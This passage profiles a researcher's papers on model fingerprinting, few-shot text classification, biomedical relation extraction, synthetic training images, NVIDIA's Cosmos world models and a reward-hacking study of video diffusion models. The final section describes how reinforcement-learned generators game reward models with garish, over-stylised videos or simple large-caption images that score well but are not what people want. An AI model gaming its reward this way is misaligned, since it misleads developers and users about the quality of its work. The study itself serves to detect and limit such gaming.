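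A model's ordinary output also contains some evidence of its identity. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to tell which of eight models, each from a different family, had written a text. It was right 81% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing, and 56% of the time after another model had paraphrased the text and the researchers had removed formatting and punctuation. Its accuracy in telling two Llama models apart was only 61% to 72%, against 50% for guessing. This limits its use in ownership disputes, which usually involve closely related models. The classifier also identifies only the likely author of a text, which doesn't show that one model was derived from another.

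Xiong and colleagues object on legal grounds that anyone with access to a model can extract any feature of this kind, so a thief could present the same evidence as the real owner. The owner would then need other proof of having had the model first, such as a dated release or a registry entry.

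## What has Xu worked on apart from backdoors?

Fifteen of the other 18 works on Xu's list fall into three groups: language processing at USC, computer-generated training images, and NVIDIA projects. Most of the work in the first two groups addresses the shortage and high cost of labelled training data.

### Learning from few labelled examples

Xu was third of the four authors, and Chen was last, on *Unified Semantic Typing with Meaningful Label Inference* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022), which lets a classifier use the names of its labels as well as examples. If "company" is label 17, an ordinary classifier has to learn what 17 stands for from examples alone, and it does this badly when there are only a handful.

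Their system, UniST, identifies the type of a thing, an event or a relation mentioned in a sentence. The same language model turns both the sentence and each label name into a list of numbers, which is a position in a shared space. UniST then ranks the labels by how close they are to the sentence. Given "Currently Ritek is the largest producer of OLEDs", the label "company" should end up close to the sentence. The training loss is

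max{c(u, v′) − c(u, v) + γ, 0}

where u is the sentence, v is a right label, v′ is a wrong one and c is their similarity. The loss reaches zero once the right label is closer than the wrong one by at least the margin γ.

Any phrase has a position in this space, so UniST can rank labels that never appeared in its training data. Huang and colleagues measured the results with F1, which combines precision P (the share of the model's answers that are right) and recall R (the share of the right answers that it finds):

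F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

On a test with 2,519 possible labels and only 1,998 training sentences, UniST scored 49.9 and the best earlier system scored 49.1. On labels with no training examples, the smaller version of UniST scored 7.2 points higher than that system. On event types, which had plenty of examples, UniST scored 68.3 and the best system scored 68.5. The label names therefore helped mainly where examples were missing.

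Xu's first paper as lead author applied a related idea to medicine. In *Can NLI Provide Proper Indirect Supervision for Low-resource Biomedical Relation Extraction?*, Xu, Ma and Chen (2022) aimed to have software read a sentence that mentions two drugs, for example, and report how they are related. The paper was an oral presentation at ACL 2023, another major language conference. Xu's undergraduate fellowship at USC supported the work.

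Their system, NBR, relies on natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Large general-purpose datasets exist for NLI, so a model can learn the skill there and apply it to medical text. This is the "indirect supervision" in Xu's research interests. One of the training sentences warns that a certain drug "must not be administered together with" another. NBR handles such a sentence as follows:

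1. It replaces both drug names with a marker for "drug", because the language model has rarely met the names themselves.
2. It takes one ready-made sentence for each possible answer. Four of these describe relations: the text gives advice about the two drugs, describes a medical effect, explains how one drug changes the body's handling of the other, or says only that they might interact. A fifth sentence says that the drugs do not interact.
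3. The language model scores how strongly the warning implies each of the five.
4. NBR picks the sentence with the highest score, which here should be the one about advice.

Suppose the scores are 2.1 for advice, 1.6 for no interaction and less for the rest (the numbers are invented). NBR gives the right answer, but training still pushes it to do better. The main loss compares the right answer y with all the candidates k:

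−ln( e^(s(y)/τ) / Σₖ e^(s(k)/τ) )

Here s is the score, and τ, which Xu and colleagues set to 0.01, controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in score. A lead of 0.5 brings this loss almost to zero. A second loss penalizes the model unless the right relation beats "no interaction" by 0.7, so a lead of 0.5 still incurs a penalty for the missing 0.2. When the drugs do not interact, "no interaction" has to beat all four relations by 0.7.

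Xu and colleagues added the second loss because most pairs of terms have no listed relation. This is true of 77% of the training pairs in ChemProt, a dataset on chemicals and proteins, and 85% in DDI, the drug-interaction dataset. Removing the loss lowered F1 on DDI by about ten points when the model had 1% of the training data, but by less than two points when it had all of it. Xu and colleagues describe the loss as teaching the model to abstain when it is uncertain, but they tested only whether it recognises pairs labelled as unrelated, which is not quite the same as abstaining when uncertain.

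The third dataset, GAD, covers genes and diseases and has no such "none of these" cases. These are the F1 scores of NBR and of the best earlier system in each test:

| Dataset | Earlier best, all data | NBR, all data | Earlier best, 8 examples per relation | NBR, 8 examples per relation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChemProt | 80.0 | 81.1 | 17.2 | 51.4 |
| DDI | 83.4 | 85.1 | 25.4 | 42.5 |
| GAD | 84.9 | 85.9 | – | – |

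The gain is very large with eight examples per relation and small with plenty of data. Even so, the F1 of 51 reached with eight examples is still too low for a doctor to rely on. With plenty of data, about half of the gain on ChemProt came from a separate model that Xu and colleagues trained just to spot unrelated pairs.

General NLI data also worked better than medical NLI data, with scores of 60.2 and 53.6 respectively when using 1% of ChemProt. Xu and colleagues suspect that the medical set was too small, since one of the general sets is 35 times larger.

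NBR is slow because it runs the language model once for every possible answer. It is also sensitive to the wording of the candidate sentences. With 1% of the DDI data, wording them in a different style lowered F1 from 60.2 to 45.8. The instruction attack, which Xu, Ma, Chen and others posted five months later, exploits a similar dependence on wording.

In an earlier USC paper, *SalKG*, Chan, Xu and colleagues (2021) worked with models that answer common-sense questions using a knowledge graph, a large collection of linked facts. Xu was second of six authors. The graph is useless for some questions, so they measured how much the graph, or a single item in it, raised the model's confidence in the right answer. They then trained the model to predict which parts would help. Accuracy rose by up to 2.76 points on one of three question sets.

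### Making training images

Software that finds objects in pictures needs thousands of images in which someone has marked every object. Xu was one of the main contributors to each of three papers, led by Yunhao Ge, on generating such images by computer.

*Neural-Sim* (Ge, Behl and colleagues, 2022), presented at the computer-vision conference ECCV, describes a system that generates and adjusts its own training images. Xu was third of nine authors and shared second authorship with Harkirat Behl. The system uses a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that learns what an object looks like from existing images and can draw it from new angles. It trains a detector on a batch of these drawn images and measures the detector's errors on images from the intended setting. It then adjusts the camera angle, zoom or lighting to reduce those errors, and repeats the process.

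Ge and colleagues tested this on 21 household objects, with training images whose angles were deliberately wrong. The detector's mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100 for finding and naming objects correctly, rose from 68.4 to 82.1 once the system could choose the angles.

Choosing the synthetic images well helped much less on real video. A detector trained on a tenth of the real frames scored 12.5. Adding synthetic images raised the score to 47.9, and choosing them well added only one more point.

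*Beyond Generation* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Xu was second of six authors and one of three with equal credit. A prompt such as "A photo of dog in a white background" produces an object that is easy to cut out. Other prompts produce empty scenes. Software pastes the objects into these scenes and records where each one is, so nobody has to mark them by hand. A filter has to remove bad pictures, because Stable Diffusion tends to put horses in a stable even when prompted for an empty one.

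A detector trained on 60,000 of these pictures and no real ones scored 43.2 on a standard test with 20 kinds of object. One trained on 1,464 real photographs scored 45.5. Ge and colleagues call the scores comparable, which is fair for that test, but 1,464 photographs is a small training set. Combining the real photographs with synthetic pictures raised the score to 68.4, which is the more useful result. The detector evidently learns different things from the two kinds of image. Ge and colleagues suggest that the synthetic pictures show whole objects, such as sofas, that people or furniture partly hide in real photographs.

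The largest of the three projects was *BEHAVIOR Vision Suite* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a simulator with 8,841 3D objects and 1,000 scenes. The CVPR computer-vision conference chose the paper as a highlight. Xu, by then at Harvard, was third of 23 authors and one of four with equal credit. In the simulator, a researcher can gradually open a cupboard, dim the lights or fill a cup while keeping everything else the same. Researchers can therefore test, for example, how dark a room must be before a detector fails, which is very hard to do with photographs. The simulator renders its images with software from NVIDIA, Xu's later employer.

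### The Cosmos world models

At NVIDIA, Xu moved from still images for detectors to video for robots and vehicles. Developers can use the Cosmos models, known as world models, to generate training data, test a robot's control software before the robot acts in the real world, or let that software act in a simulated scene that responds to it.

Xu lists four Cosmos reports from 2025. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* introduces the Cosmos family of models. *Cosmos-Transfer1* describes a model that turns simple maps of a scene, such as outlines and distances, into realistic video. *Cosmos-Reason1* covers language models that interpret what is happening in a scene and select a next step. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* presents Cosmos-Predict2.5, which was trained on 200 million video clips and generates video from text, an image or another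 video.

The list gives the author of each report as the "NVIDIA Cosmos Team" and names only Xu individually, so it does not show what Xu contributed or how much.

### Why video generators cheat, and a way to limit it

Xu's contribution is easier to identify in Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, where Xu was third of 18 authors. The first author, Haotian Ye, did the work as an intern at NVIDIA. The paper is probably the closest of the listed NVIDIA papers to Xu's stated interest in AI safety, because it deals with reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the measure used in training while doing worse at what the measure was meant to capture.

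Cosmos-Predict2.5 is a diffusion model, which makes a video by starting from random noise and removing a little at a time. It learns to do this by predicting the noise that was added to real videos. Developers then often improve such a model with reinforcement learning. The model makes several videos for each prompt, a second model (the reward model) scores them, and training makes the first model more likely to produce videos like the high-scoring ones.

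The reward model is only a rough stand-in for human taste. It learned from people's ratings of fairly normal videos, so its scores for strange ones mean little. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The usual aim is to maximise

J = E[r(x₀, c)/β] − D(p_θ ‖ p_ref)

Here r is the reward for a finished video x₀ made from prompt c, p_θ is the model in training, p_ref is the original model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. D, the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how much the two models differ, averaged over videos from the model in training.

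Ye and colleagues attribute the method's problem to that average. As the model is optimized for reward, its half-finished videos stop resembling anything the original model was trained on, so the original model's predictions about them become unreliable. The drift at each step may be small, but it adds up over the many steps needed to generate a video. When they made the penalty much stronger than usual in one run, the measured divergence stayed stable, but the videos still developed unrealistic noisy textures.

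Their alternative, DDRL, measures the penalty on data instead. While the model learns from its rewards, it also keeps doing its original exercise of guessing the noise in good videos. The objective becomes

J = E[λ((r(x₀, c) − Z)/β)] − L(θ; p_data)

L = E[wₜ ‖ε_θ(xₜ, t, c) − ε‖²]

L is the ordinary training loss for a diffusion model, where xₜ is a video from the data with noise ε added, t is the noise level, ε_θ is the model's estimate of the noise, and wₜ is a weight. Z is a kind of average reward, and λ(u) = −e^(−u) increases with the reward. The data can be real videos or videos the original model generated beforehand. NVIDIA notes in its summary of the work that neither option requires keeping a copy of the original model during training.

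Ye and colleagues prove that the best possible model under this objective satisfies

p*(x₀ | c) ∝ p_data(x₀ | c) · e^(r(x₀, c)/β)

If two videos are equally common in the data and r/β is 0.7 higher for one of them, the model should make that one about twice as often. A kind of video that never occurs in the data has zero probability regardless of its reward.

The case for DDRL depends on the experiments. When the data come from the original model, the usual objective has the same ideal solution as DDRL, so DDRL's advantage has to come from how training behaves in practice. The proof also doesn't strictly cover the version that Ye and colleagues ran, which leaves out λ to keep its rewards on the same scale as those of the methods they compared it with. They note that simply replacing the usual penalty with one measured on data leads to a different solution.

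The experiments used about a million hours of computing on NVIDIA's H100 chips. Ye and colleagues compared DDRL with two existing methods, DanceGRPO and FlowGRPO, on Cosmos models with two billion and 14 billion parameters. Fifteen people made about 9,600 comparisons between pairs of videos, choosing the better one or calling it a tie without knowing which method had made which.

These results are for the smaller model making videos from text. The reward is the mean of the three scores before it. The last column is the share of comparisons a method won against DDRL minus the share it lost.

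| Method | Match to prompt | Motion | Visual quality | Reward | Votes against DDRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reinforcement learning | 1.69 | −0.45 | −0.01 | 0.408 | −22.9 points |
| DanceGRPO | 1.50 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.715 | −10.5 points |
| FlowGRPO | 1.67 | −0.43 | −0.02 | 0.408 | −6.7 points |
| DDRL | 1.76 | −0.19 | 0.24 | 0.604 | – |

DanceGRPO has the highest reward, but voters preferred DDRL. The three scores help explain why. DDRL improved all three, while DanceGRPO gained 0.61 on motion and 0.50 on visual quality but lost 0.19 on matching the prompt. DanceGRPO's average still rose by 0.31. For a prompt about a paintbrush lifting red paint from a sheet, DanceGRPO's video scored 1.19 and DDRL's 0.73, even though DanceGRPO's did not show what the prompt asked for. The quality scores are also only a model's estimates, and Ye and colleagues found that DanceGRPO tended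 to get high ones with garish, over-stylised pictures.

In a test on still images, the reward measured only whether Stable Diffusion 3.5 spelled the words in a picture correctly. DanceGRPO raised the score from 0.566 to 0.846 and DDRL raised it to 0.823, but DDRL won the vote by 53 points. DanceGRPO had learned to make very simple pictures with large captions in the middle, which are easy to read but not what most people want. DDRL used only synthetic data in this test, so it does not need the original training set.

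The older methods did better in the video votes than Ye and colleagues suggest. DDRL beat the original model, which had no reward training, by 22.9 points but beat DanceGRPO by only 10.5, so DanceGRPO had probably improved the videos overall, despite the hacking. The same pattern appears in seven of the eight combinations of model size, reward model and prompt type. The older methods clearly did harm in runs twice as long, after which voters preferred the original model's videos to those from either method. In those longer runs, DDRL won 32% of its comparisons with the original model, lost 16% and tied the rest.

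Voters preferred DDRL in all 24 of the main video comparisons, which is unlikely to be chance. But if the votes were spread evenly, each comparison had only about 400, so chance could explain any single margin under seven points, and roughly half of the margins were that small. About half of the voters had also co-written the paper. They did not know which method had made each video, but they may have recognised the look of their own.

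NVIDIA used DDRL to train its released Cosmos-Predict2.5 models. Developers still need an automatic test for reward hacking, since few can afford thousands of human votes. As a rule of thumb, Ye and colleagues suggest that if a model's ordinary training loss has risen by more than 10%, most of its videos are hacked.
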